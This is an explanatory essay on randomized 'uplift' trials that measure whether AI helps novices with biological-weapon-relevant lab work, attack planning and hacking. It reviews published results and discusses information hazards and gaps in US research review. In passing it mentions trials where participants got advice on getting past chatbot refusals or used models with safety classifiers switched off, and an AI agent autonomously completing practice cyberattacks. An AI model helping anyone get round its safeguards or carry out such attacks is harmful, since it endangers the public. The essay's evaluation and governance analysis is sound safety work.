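# Ethical and practical limits on randomized trials of hazardous AI capabilities

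## What is an uplift trial, and whom could it harm?

An uplift trial is a randomized experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on tasks relevant to serious harm, such as laboratory work that could help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers give some participants the AI system and the others only ordinary tools, usually the internet, then compare how well the two groups do. These trials belong to a wider group of human uplift studies, some of which test programmers or customer-service staff. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) notes that results from human uplift studies increasingly inform how companies release AI models and how governments regulate them. The method comes from medicine, but medical ethics fits it less well, because an experiment on whether AI helps people acquire dangerous skills may teach participants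 those skills, and its published results may help someone plan an attack.

### An invented trial

Suppose a research group wants to know whether a chatbot would help an untrained person with the kind of laboratory work that a biological weapon would require. The group recruits 200 adults who have never worked in a laboratory. It randomly assigns 100 to the *AI arm*, where they may use the chatbot and the internet, and 100 to the *control arm*, where they may use the internet but every chatbot is blocked. Everyone gets the same kind of bench, the same equipment and four weeks to make a harmless strain of bacteria glow green. An assessor who does not know which arm each sample came from then marks it pass or fail. Thirty people pass in the AI arm and twenty in the control arm.

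*Uplift* is how much access to the AI system changes what people can do, compared with specified existing tools. Here it is ten percentage points. Researchers often report it as a *risk ratio*, the success rate in the AI arm divided by the rate in the control arm, which here is 30% ÷ 20% = 1.5. (The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the event researchers count is often an illness or a death.) Uplift depends as much on the control arm's tools as on the AI system. If the control arm had used last year's chatbot as well as the internet, the same thirty passes in the AI arm might have meant no uplift.

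A person can learn a task for the first time only once, so researchers can't compare how the same person does with and without the chatbot. Instead, they randomly assign people to one arm or the other. If people chose their own arm, the keen and the technically minded might all pick the chatbot, and the researchers would mistake their talent for an effect of the chatbot. Random assignment spreads talent, patience and steady hands about evenly across the arms, so a gap at the end comes either from the chatbot or from luck. In a trial of this size, even if the chatbot made no difference and everyone had a one-in-four chance of passing, luck would produce a gap of ten or more passes, in either direction, about one time in eight.

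The participants are *novices*, people with little or no training in the field, though the exact cutoff varies. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 novices, which admitted people with up to two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Novices are the natural group to study if the worry is that AI enlarges the pool of people who could attempt something terrible. But results for novices do not carry over to other groups. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that states and groups with similar resources may gain less in relative terms, because they start from a high level, but that even a modest gain could matter more in their hands.

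Making bacteria glow is a *proxy task*, a harmless task that needs skills similar to those of a dangerous one. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked volunteers to make bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Their ten-person pilot took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. They reasoned that the procedure resembled ones a malicious actor might find useful but would not expose the volunteers to excessive hazards. Concluding that novices who can do the proxy task could also do something worse is always an inference, and its strength depends on how similar the two tasks are.

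The research group also has to decide which of the chatbot's protections to leave in place. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and many add a *safety classifier*, a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests or answers. An *unrestricted model* is one given to participants with some or all of these protections removed. In the invented trial, the developer switches off the classifier but keeps the trained refusals. Hong and colleagues also ran their trial with the classifiers off. Switching off the filter makes the result easier to interpret, because if the AI arm did no better with it on, nobody could tell whether the model lacked the information or the filter had blocked it. A determined attacker might also get past the filter. But with the filter off, strangers spend weeks with a model that may answer questions the public version would not.

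This vocabulary is not settled. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses of "uplift": researchers at the think tank RAND count any increase in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute uses the word with bad actors and harmful tasks in mind, and OpenAI has applied it to a model's improvement from one version to the next, with no human user involved. Paskov and colleagues call the word a misnomer because it implies a gain and some studies find none.

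### Why not test the model alone?

Developers routinely test their models on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions with known answers. These are cheaper than trials with people, and much safer because they don't train novices. But a benchmark score describes what a model can do when someone who knows the subject has written the question. A novice has to think of the question, notice when the answer is wrong, and then carry out the work by hand. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the background for the first two, and common biology benchmarks don't cover the hands-on work. How novices use the model also matters. In the AI arm of Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although asking about a photograph of a failed experiment is an obvious use of the model.

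Novices using AI can fall short of what the model can do alone, even on tasks that require no laboratory skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on biology problems that they solved entirely at a computer. The novices with AI did much better than those without it, but the models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them.

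A benchmark can also understate how much models help a person. It usually records a single answer to a single question, whereas a person can go back and forth with several models for hours (Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks) and may end up with more than any one answer contained. Nobody can tell from the score alone which error is larger.

At first this hardly mattered, because a model that did worse than experts on questions about laboratory work seemed unlikely to turn a novice into an expert, and developers could use its low score to help rule out the danger. That reasoning broke down in early 2025, when OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. An essay from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argues that once models beat experts on most of these benchmarks,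 benchmarks alone can no longer settle whether a model is dangerous, and somebody has to measure the model and its user together.

Models beat experts on some tests but not on others. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025) gives results for several models, including o3. All of them scored above the human average of 40% on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, but below the median expert's 42% on 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols. To rule out a danger, a developer needs low scores on all the tests, and by then no developer had them. But a high score was only weak evidence of danger, as Hong and colleagues' trial showed when it found no significant difference between the arms in how many novices completed the core tasks.

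### Four groups at risk

**Participants during the trial.** The plainest route to harm is an accident. People with no laboratory experience handle unfamiliar equipment, and the researchers hold back technical instruction on purpose, because good teaching would drown out whatever the AI contributes. Hong and colleagues gave everyone safety training but did not tell them which materials to use; participants had to find the right ones in an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The AI arm carries a hazard of its own, which is confident bad advice. While Romero-Severson and colleagues were preparing their pilot, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. That wastes an afternoon. The same confidence about which two liquids to combine could injure someone, and Romero-Severson and colleagues accordingly reject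 any protocol in which a likely mistake could produce something hazardous, even if every ingredient is harmless by itself. (Trials of persuasion or emotional dependence are a different case, since there the conversation with the AI is what may do the harm.)

**Staff and bystanders.** Supervisors and technicians work in the same room as the participants, so an accident could harm them too. People outside could be exposed through a spill, a contaminated sleeve, or an infected participant who takes the bus home. The risk depends almost entirely on the materials. Harmless bacteria pose little danger outside the building, but anything that can spread from person to person could reach people far from it.

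**A trial gives participants practice, which could harm outsiders if one of them later misuses a skill.** Anyone who attended every session of Hong and colleagues' study spent 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory, including members of the control arm, who worked at the same tasks without AI. A participant might already have violent intentions, or form them years later. He would leave with some manual skill, a sense of which steps are hard and, if he was in the AI arm, experience of getting useful help from a chatbot. If he then obtained dangerous materials, he could use what he learned to hurt strangers. Someone might even enrol for that purpose.

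Every step in that chain is unlikely, and ordinary university courses teach many of the same techniques to far more people than any trial will. With a well-chosen proxy task, the added danger is probably very small, but not zero. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a shortage of expertise and the difficulty of physical execution are the main things holding back lone actors, even those with AI to inform them, and a laboratory trial gives participants hours of hands-on practice. The danger also grows as the task becomes more like the hazardous work it stands in for, and anyone who wants stronger evidence will want a closer match.

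An uplift trial can harm outsiders if its published report helps an attacker, even if no participant does anything wrong. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) gave this kind of danger its standard name and definition. An *information hazard* is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A careful uplift trial can therefore be more hazardous to publish than a sloppy one, because its findings are more likely to be true.

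Bostrom's paper catalogues information hazards, and several closely fit a trial report. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as those in a trial transcript where a model helps a novice past a difficult step. An *idea hazard* requires no details. Bostrom observes that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to succeed in repeating it, and a report that untrained people managed it in eight weeks would be such a demonstration. An *attention hazard* can arise even when every fact is already public. An attacker must search among countless ways of doing harm, so a table showing where AI helped most, or where most novices got stuck, could shorten the search. Disappointing results can also help an attacker, because the steps that defeated everyone show which skills to recruit. Bostrom uses the term *enemy hazard* when information strengthens an adversary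 in any of these ways.

Silence is only a partial remedy. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable.

### The contrast with a drug trial

In an uplift trial with a harmless proxy task, the worst outcomes, however improbable, fall on people who have never heard of the trial and had no chance to refuse. The participants face roughly the hazards of a beginners' laboratory class. In an ordinary drug trial, by contrast, the main danger is the drug, and the people who take it have been told the risks and agreed to them.

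Some medical studies also put people other than their participants at risk. In a human infection challenge study, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, who might then infect others. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes how to bring that risk close to zero through rigorous biosafety at the research centre and strict isolation of the volunteers while they are contagious. Some HIV studies ask participants to interrupt their treatment, which puts their sexual partners at risk of infection. *How to Address the Risk of HIV Transmission in Remission Studies* points out that those partners are not legally study participants, since nobody is studying them or collecting information about them.

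These cases resemble uplift trials in who bears the risk, but the same remedy would not work for uplift trials. Infected volunteers can stay isolated until they are no longer contagious, but there is no similar point at which a skill stops being a risk, and researchers cannot recall a paper once people have read it. Researchers in an HIV study can also identify participants' partners, and might warn them or ask their permission, whereas the victims of a future attack could be anyone.

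A trial without bystanders' consent is not necessarily wrong. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, argues that people have no general right to veto risks. A driver imposes a tiny risk of death on every pedestrian he passes and doesn't need their permission, and nearly all research would stop if every affected person had to agree. Walen (2020), in *Using, risking, and consent*, finds a moral difference between research subjects and bystanders: research uses its subjects as a means, which is why they must normally consent to substantial risks, but it endangers bystanders without using them.

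Both arguments seem right, and they show that missing consent does not rule a trial out. But Steel's examples involve small and familiar risks, and the outcome that matters most in an uplift trial is neither small nor familiar. The arguments also leave open how much risk researchers may place on people who cannot refuse it, and Steel notes that US regulations set no specific limit.

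## Which trials have been run, and what did they find?

Most uplift trials so far have tested whether AI helps people write attack plans or answer hard biology questions. A few have tested novices doing laboratory work, and one large randomized trial has covered hacking. The results differ a lot, and much of the difference comes from what participants had to produce. Experts who score a plan are guessing whether it would work. A correct answer shows that someone has the information, but not that they can use it. Laboratory results depend less on opinion because researchers can observe the outcome, such as whether cells survived.

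### Attack plans on paper

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) describe a planning exercise they ran at RAND with chatbots from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three people played attackers. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for a biological attack that fitted one of four fictional scenarios. Of the three teams on each scenario, one had only the internet, and the other two also had a chatbot and some advice on getting past its refusals.

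Eight experts in biology or security then judged the plans, giving each a score from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and another for operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan with 9 for biology and 1 for operations therefore gets √(9 × 1) = 3, rather than the 5 an ordinary average would give. The lower score makes sense because an attack fails if either the biology or the operation fails.

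The teams with a chatbot did not write significantly better plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the p-value as 0.64, meaning that if the chatbots had made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance 64% of the time. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the chatbots of the day could not help with attack planning.

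Twelve teams are too few to support such a strong conclusion. Only four of them lacked a chatbot, and Mouton and colleagues think that differences in the members' skills and backgrounds probably mattered much more than the chatbot did. We can also learn little about novices from the exercise, since the recommended team included someone with biology experience. Three extra teams lacked that experience, but all three had a chatbot, so there was no similar team without one for comparison.

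OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial of GPT-4 in which people worked individually instead of in teams. Fifty participants were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use the internet alone. Each participant completed five written research tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which came from participants with GPT-4.

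The biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher. On completeness, the gains were 0.82 points for biologists and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant. People with GPT-4 were no faster and did not find the tasks any easier.

GPT-4 appeared to help the biologists more than the students, but the trial can't show whether the larger gain came from the biologists' training or from their use of an unrestricted model. They had a research version that answered risky biology questions without refusing, while the students had ordinary GPT-4. OpenAI also points out that the completeness scores may favor participants with GPT-4, because chatbots write at length, whereas someone searching the internet may find a detail and understand that it matters but not write it down.

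OpenAI interpreted its results as showing at most a mild uplift, while RAND had found none. The two results are compatible because neither study was large enough to distinguish a modest effect from no effect.

In 2025 Anthropic reported a much larger effect from its trial of Claude Opus 4. Participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with the model scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues note that the trial was one reason the company released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They also criticize earlier uplift studies for being extremely small, some with only eight to ten participants.

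The 2.53 is a ratio of marks, so it does not mean that 2.53 times as many people would have succeeded. A plan can earn most of the available marks and still contain one error that would make it fail. Anthropic reported that in a trial of an earlier model, even the best plan written with AI had such mistakes. According to its 2026 system card, Claude Mythos Preview significantly improved the scores of PhD-level biologists, but nobody produced a plan that the graders considered fully workable.

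In the largest planning study, Gupta and colleagues tested an unnamed model for Amazon before its release. They recruited 527 people with little relevant training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some people planned for a day with the model and some for a day without it. Others planned without it on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second. Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least one point on a scale from 0 to 10, and appeared both in plans that people wrote from scratch with the model and in plans that they revised with it.

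Only the radiological plans met that standard. Amazon then added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content filter, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold on a second test.

The double requirement protects against a weakness in the revision test. Most people improve a plan if they get a second day, with or without a chatbot, and nobody in this study had a second day without the model. Plans written from scratch don't have this problem. A separate concern for the whole study is that Gupta and colleagues describe balancing the groups by experience with chatbots, which is sensible but doesn't replace random assignment.

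The study also shows why the quality of a model's answers is a poor measure of uplift. Reviewers rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases, more than in any other domain, yet the chemical plans showed no material uplift. Good instruction adds little if people can find much the same information with a search engine.

### Novices at the bench

In the Los Alamos pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues gave five volunteers ChatGPT o1 and internet access, and gave five others internet access only. The task took three days. On the first attempt, three people in the AI arm and one in the control arm completed it.

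Four of the ten volunteers succeeded. If the same four people would have succeeded with or without ChatGPT, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the AI arm about one time in four. So the pilot is consistent with uplift, as Romero-Severson and colleagues say, but also with luck. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, which makes it harder to know what the volunteers could have done by themselves.

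The paper's second-attempt figures are inconsistent. One more person succeeded in each arm, which should bring the totals to four and two, but the paper gives four and three. Until someone corrects this, only the first-attempt figures are worth quoting.

By far the strongest laboratory evidence comes from a trial that Hong and colleagues ran at Active Site, a research nonprofit, from June to August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 novices to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm. Four in five were undergraduates and half studied a biological subject, but few had much laboratory experience. There were 39 four-hour sessions. Participants in the control arm could watch YouTube, read textbooks and papers, and read discussion forums without posting, but software blocked chatbots and the AI summaries on search pages. The AI arm had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google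 DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone took a four-hour course on using chatbots before being assigned to an arm, so the AI arm did not get extra teaching.

The participants worked on five tasks. Hong and colleagues treated three as the core: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Together, these tasks stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered whether a participant completed all three as their main outcome. Researchers who didn't know which arm a sample came from checked whether it passed.

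Four people in the AI arm completed the core tasks (5.2%), against five in the control arm (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. With only nine successes in the whole trial, two more in the AI arm would have raised the ratio to about 1.2.

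So the trial shows that the whole sequence was much harder for novices than almost anyone had expected, not that AI was useless, and certainly not that it got in the way. When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would succeed. The experts in a companion forecasting study predicted 12% and 27%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, lists these experts as 30 people with a strong forecasting record, 30 specialists in biosecurity and 17 in virology.

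The result was at least as much a surprise about laboratory work as about AI, though many people focused on AI. The forecasters were plainly wrong that 27% of the AI arm would succeed, but their predictions for the two arms imply a risk ratio of 2.25, which is within the trial's interval.

The AI arm had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The widest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI arm and 55% of the control arm succeeded. That difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), even on a one-sided test, which can only detect an advantage for the AI arm. The AI arm also finished the cell task about six days sooner. Among people who came to at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 80% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. But that comparison excludes everyone who dropped out, and the people who dropped out of the AI arm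 may differ from those who dropped out of the control arm, though their numbers were similar (13 and 12).

Low success rates hide a lot of partial progress, so Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people got past each. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of them. (Active Site's summary of the trial gives 16 out of 17 steps, probably because it divides the tasks differently.) These steps are not independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. A few persistent people can therefore put one arm ahead at every step. Hong and colleagues also used a statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps. For each task, it gives a probability between 81% and 96% that AI helped people get further. This is decent evidence that AI helped novices start and continue the tasks, but it doesn't show whether AI helped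 them finish.

Hong and colleagues also tried to get a single estimate from all five tasks using partial pooling, which estimates the effect of AI on each task partly from that task's results and partly from the others'. The estimate for a task that hardly anyone completed therefore depends heavily on results from tasks that many people completed. This raises the estimate for the core sequence from a raw figure of 0.79 to 1.32, in favour of AI. For a typical task of this kind, including ones nobody has tested, the method gives a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 85% that AI helps at all.

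The 1.42 figure is probably the best single estimate available of AI's effect on novices' lab work in mid-2025, but it has limitations. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, although several other versions of the model gave similar overall estimates. The analysis also relies on the five tasks being similar enough for results on one to inform estimates for the others. Participants could choose which tasks to work on and had to pass some before starting others, so the results for each task are not independent of the rest.

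The result is also a ratio, which can make a small absolute difference sound large. If 6.6 people in a hundred complete the core tasks without AI, a risk ratio of 1.32 raises that to 8.7, or about two more people in every hundred.

Conversations from the trial may help explain why the models didn't help more. They suggest that the models were good at giving step-by-step instructions for routine work but much worse on the DNA task, where they often gave wrong answers. Both arms rated YouTube as more useful than any single chatbot, which isn't surprising when people have to learn hand movements. People who used the models heavily did no better at growing cells than people who used them lightly. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while participants without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

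The trial left out some parts of a real attempt, since it provided a laboratory with equipment and materials and did not require participants to join the tasks into one continuous project. But participants also could not ask other people for help, study at home or continue after eight weeks, all of which a determined person could do. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

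### Why novices did so much better at a computer

The computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, who worked mostly at Scale AI and SecureBio, appears to contradict all this. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

The figure is an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. Odds compare successes with failures, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. The novices without AI were right about 5% of the time, and those with it a little over 17%. The group with AI was therefore about three and a half times as accurate, not four, which is still a large effect.

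The study had 57 participants. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned the 47 with a technical background to work with or without AI, usually on one long task each. The other ten, who came from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered a series of questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. Alternating makes more sense here than in a laboratory because every question is new, but it isn't randomization, and the headline figure is based partly on those ten people.

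On a test of practical virology questions, novices with AI scored 27.7% and novices without it scored 5.1%. This large gap, 22.6 percentage points, measures the uplift from AI. Experts with internet access but no AI scored 22.2%. They had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison with them somewhat favors the novices with AI.

The choice of models does not explain why the two trials had such different results, because participants in both had access to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, among others. Safety filters do not explain the difference either, because they were switched off in the laboratory trial.

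A better explanation is that participants in the computer study only had to produce answers. Four in five of those with AI said it had given them direct answers to key questions, which they could then submit. A novice in the lab who gets an equally good answer still has to carry out the procedure, and the cells die if the work is clumsy.

The control arms also had very different chances. The benchmark questions were so hard that novices with a search engine got almost nothing right, which left AI plenty of room to help. In the laboratory, the internet was a serious competitor. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar on the one benchmark where AI did not help. There they gave every participant the research paper that the task depended on, and the people without AI scored slightly higher, 58.2% to 53.4%. Once everyone had the main source, the chatbot's advantage disappeared. (Refusals by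 the models and a missing part of the instructions also affected that benchmark, so I would not lean on it too hard were it the only evidence.)

Success in the laboratory also depended on completing a series of tasks. A novice who got help with the cells still failed if they could not do the DNA work, where the models were weakest. A benchmark scores each question separately, so a wrong answer to one does not affect the score on the next.

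The two findings are therefore compatible. Mid-2025 models greatly increased how many hard questions novices could answer, and probably modestly increased their success at laboratory work. Using the first increase as an estimate of the second would greatly overstate how much the models helped in the laboratory.

In the computer study, Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the people with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. Scale AI's summary describes this as nearly 90% of participants "indicating no meaningful barriers", which is a stronger claim. The figure is weak evidence about how well the safeguards worked, because it comes from an analysis of what people wrote, and someone who never mentioned a refusal may still have met one.

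### Hacking

Hacking trials don't need a laboratory, because the attack itself takes place on a computer. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes an early study that Meta ran of Llama 3 405B. Sixty-two employees, half of them security experts, spent an hour attacking a practice target with a search engine, then another hour with the model as well. The study had no control arm, so the model's effect cannot be separated from that of the extra hour's practice.

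*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants, half of whom had AI tools, attempted three chains of tasks, each amounting to a complete attack on a practice system.

Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with more technical skill. The estimates for completing a whole attack were generally not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the opening questions of each chain, and Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them some basic skills and a reason to keep going. This resembles the laboratory result, where AI also seems to have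 helped people get further without clearly helping more of them finish.

Among novices who finished a challenge, those with AI were 2.2 times faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. It is also less trustworthy than the completion rates because it compares only people who finished, and AI may have changed which people did. Half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those people had to ask at least three more times. The trial therefore measured models with safeguards in place, and an unrestricted model might have helped more.

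Within a month of publishing the trial, the same group surpassed its result by giving the challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer instead of only advising the user (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). Participants in the trial had eight hours. Claude Code, using the 4.6 versions of Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the human mainly dealt with processes that had stalled.

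This test involved only the models, with no novices or control arm, so it does not measure uplift directly. Still, if a tool can do the whole job from a plain request, a novice who can install it needs very little skill. Nobody was defending the practice systems, which makes them easier than many real targets. But the trial's reassuring finding, that novices with AI almost never completed the harder attacks, came from people using 2025 chatbots and does not describe the tools available by the time the report came out.

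### Which models the results cover

Every result belongs to particular models, and most of those models are now old.

| Trial | What participants did | AI systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mouton and colleagues | Planned attacks | Two chatbots from summer 2023 |
| OpenAI | Answered written research tasks | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic's 2025 trial | Planned the acquisition of a weapon | Claude Opus 4 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Planned attacks | One unnamed pre-release model |
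| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Laboratory work | ChatGPT o1 |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work | Claude 4 series, Gemini 2.5 series, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 series; GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added near the end |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answered questions and wrote code | o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and others |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Attacked practice computer systems | o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others |

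By early October 2026, nobody had published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. The hacking result went out of date quickly, so the 2025 laboratory figures may also be unreliable for current models, but we don't know how wrong they are. An AI agent can type every command in a cyberattack, whereas a novice in a laboratory still has to do the work by hand. Better models might correct the wrong answers about DNA without improving novices' manual skills.

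GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, an essay about the Active Site trial, recommends new trials about every six months but acknowledges that long, rigorous studies do not fit companies' model release schedules. It also calls for pilot studies of whether AI helps experts, which are harder to design. The laboratory trials so far have tested novices. A trained biologist, who can spot wrong answers and already has practical laboratory skills, might get much more out of the same model.

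## Which committees must approve a trial, and which risks do they leave out?

No general US law requires anyone to decide, before an uplift trial begins, whether it might help an attacker. An *institutional review board* (IRB), a committee that reviews research on people, protects the participants. An *institutional biosafety committee* (IBC) reviews the biological materials and containment used in laboratory work. Federal policy on *dual-use* research, meaning research that could be used for good or harm, focuses on experiments that could make a germ more dangerous. A privately funded trial may need none of these reviews. A trial could also pass all of them without anyone asking what its participants will be able to do afterwards or who will read the results.

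### Which trials the Common Rule covers

Most US review of research on people follows the Common Rule, a regulation that some twenty federal agencies share. Lawyers often cite it as 45 CFR 46, its number in the regulations of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) gives the full wording.

Under the rule, research is a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. A living person is a human subject if an investigator obtains information about them by intervening or interacting with them, and then uses or studies that information. Changing someone's surroundings for research counts as an intervention. A group is therefore doing research on human subjects if it gives half its volunteers a chatbot, blocks chatbots for the rest and plans to report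 the difference.

People can disagree about what counts as "generalizable." A company might run the same experiment only to decide whether to release one model, and claim that it was checking a product. That claim is weaker if the company designed the study so that regulators and other developers could learn from it.

The rule leaves a wider gap for governments because it does not count authorized operational activities in support of intelligence, defense or other national security missions as research. Each agency decides which of its activities qualify. An agency testing whether a chatbot could help a terrorist might well use this exclusion. Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, did not use it for its pilot. According to Romero-Severson and colleagues, the laboratory's own review board approved the study as human-subjects research before anyone enrolled.

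The rule applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, including work abroad. It applies project by project, so a company that holds federal contracts for other work can still pay for an uplift trial itself without coming under the rule.

The rule exempts some research, and two of its exemptions could matter here. One covers studies of normal educational practices in ordinary educational settings, such as a comparison of two teaching methods. A study in which a university gave half of a biology class a chatbot for its usual coursework might qualify, even if the coursework included techniques an attacker would need.

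The other exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance and who respond in speech, writing or on a recording. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, physically non-invasive and unlikely to cause participants lasting harm. The rule's examples include online games and puzzles. The researchers must also keep the data anonymous, show that disclosing the answers would not damage the participants, or have an IRB check the privacy arrangements.

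An eight-week laboratory trial cannot meet those conditions, because it isn't brief and its main data come from tubes of cells. A planning study is harder to classify. Someone who spends an afternoon at a computer answering questions about weapons gives only written responses and probably comes to no harm. A research team could reasonably argue that such a study was exempt, even if the model's safety classifier was off, because the conditions concern harm to the subjects and not what they learn. If the study were exempt, an IRB would at most check the privacy arrangements.

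### What an IRB may weigh

An IRB must have at least five members, including someone mainly concerned with science, someone mainly concerned with nonscientific matters, and someone with no tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest may supply information but may not otherwise take part in the review. The board can also invite outside specialists to advise it, but they have no vote. A biosecurity expert can therefore vote on an uplift trial only if the institution appoints them as a member.

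These boards can require changes to a study or reject it, and they usually review continuing research at least once a year. Researchers must get approval before changing anything in a study, except to remove an immediate hazard.

To approve a study, the IRB must find that the researchers have minimized the risks to subjects. It must also find those risks reasonable in relation to any benefits to the subjects and to the importance of the knowledge expected from the study. Other criteria concern fair selection, informed consent, safety monitoring and privacy.

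Under 46.111(a)(2), the paragraph on risks and benefits, an IRB should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks within its responsibility. The paragraph gives only one example, the possible effect of the research on public policy. The Food and Drug Administration has the same clause in its separate rule for IRBs, and the Social Security Administration has it in its version of the Common Rule.

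The clause has a sensible purpose. Without it, a committee could block a sound study of welfare payments because its members disliked the laws the study might encourage. Most IRBs are also poor judges of what society will do with a finding in ten years.

The clause leaves out some of the risks of an uplift trial. In the invented trial described earlier, where 200 novices try to make bacteria glow, the IRB would ask about risks to subjects: whether participants could injure or infect themselves, whether the pay was high enough to cloud their judgment, and whether their chat records might leak.

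The approval criteria mention only risks to subjects, which leaves out a technician in the same room or a stranger on the bus home. An IRB may ask about risks to bystanders, but it doesn't have to weigh them before approving the trial. If something unexpected goes wrong, researchers must report it promptly, and that rule does include risks to "others".

The clause on long-range effects doesn't obviously apply to the risk that a participant later misuses a skill learned in the trial, since "knowledge gained in the research" most naturally means the findings, not a participant's skill with a pipette. But the victims would again be people outside the study, so an IRB could consider this risk only indirectly, for example by asking whether police might one day suspect an innocent participant because of what the trial had taught them.

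Publication is the clearest case. An attacker who reads which steps defeated most novices, and recruits someone who can do them, is applying knowledge gained in the research. An IRB could dispute that this puts the harm outside its review, because harm that comes a month after publication is hardly "long-range", the drafters were apparently thinking about politics rather than crime, and "should not" is softer than the "shall" that introduces the approval criteria. These arguments might allow a willing IRB to consider the danger, but they don't oblige it to.

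The clause also makes the comparison of risks and benefits uneven. An IRB may count the importance of the knowledge as a benefit, and in an uplift trial nearly all of that importance comes from how companies and governments will use the results. So the board can count the good that comes from applying the findings but not the harm. This matters little in most research, but the same table from an uplift trial might help an attacker choose questions as well as help a developer decide which requests to block.

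Suppose researchers are choosing between two tasks that are equally safe for participants, but one is much closer to real weapons work. The closer task would produce more important knowledge at the same risk to participants, so it is the better choice under the rule's criteria, even though it could leave participants with more dangerous skills and lead to a more dangerous paper.

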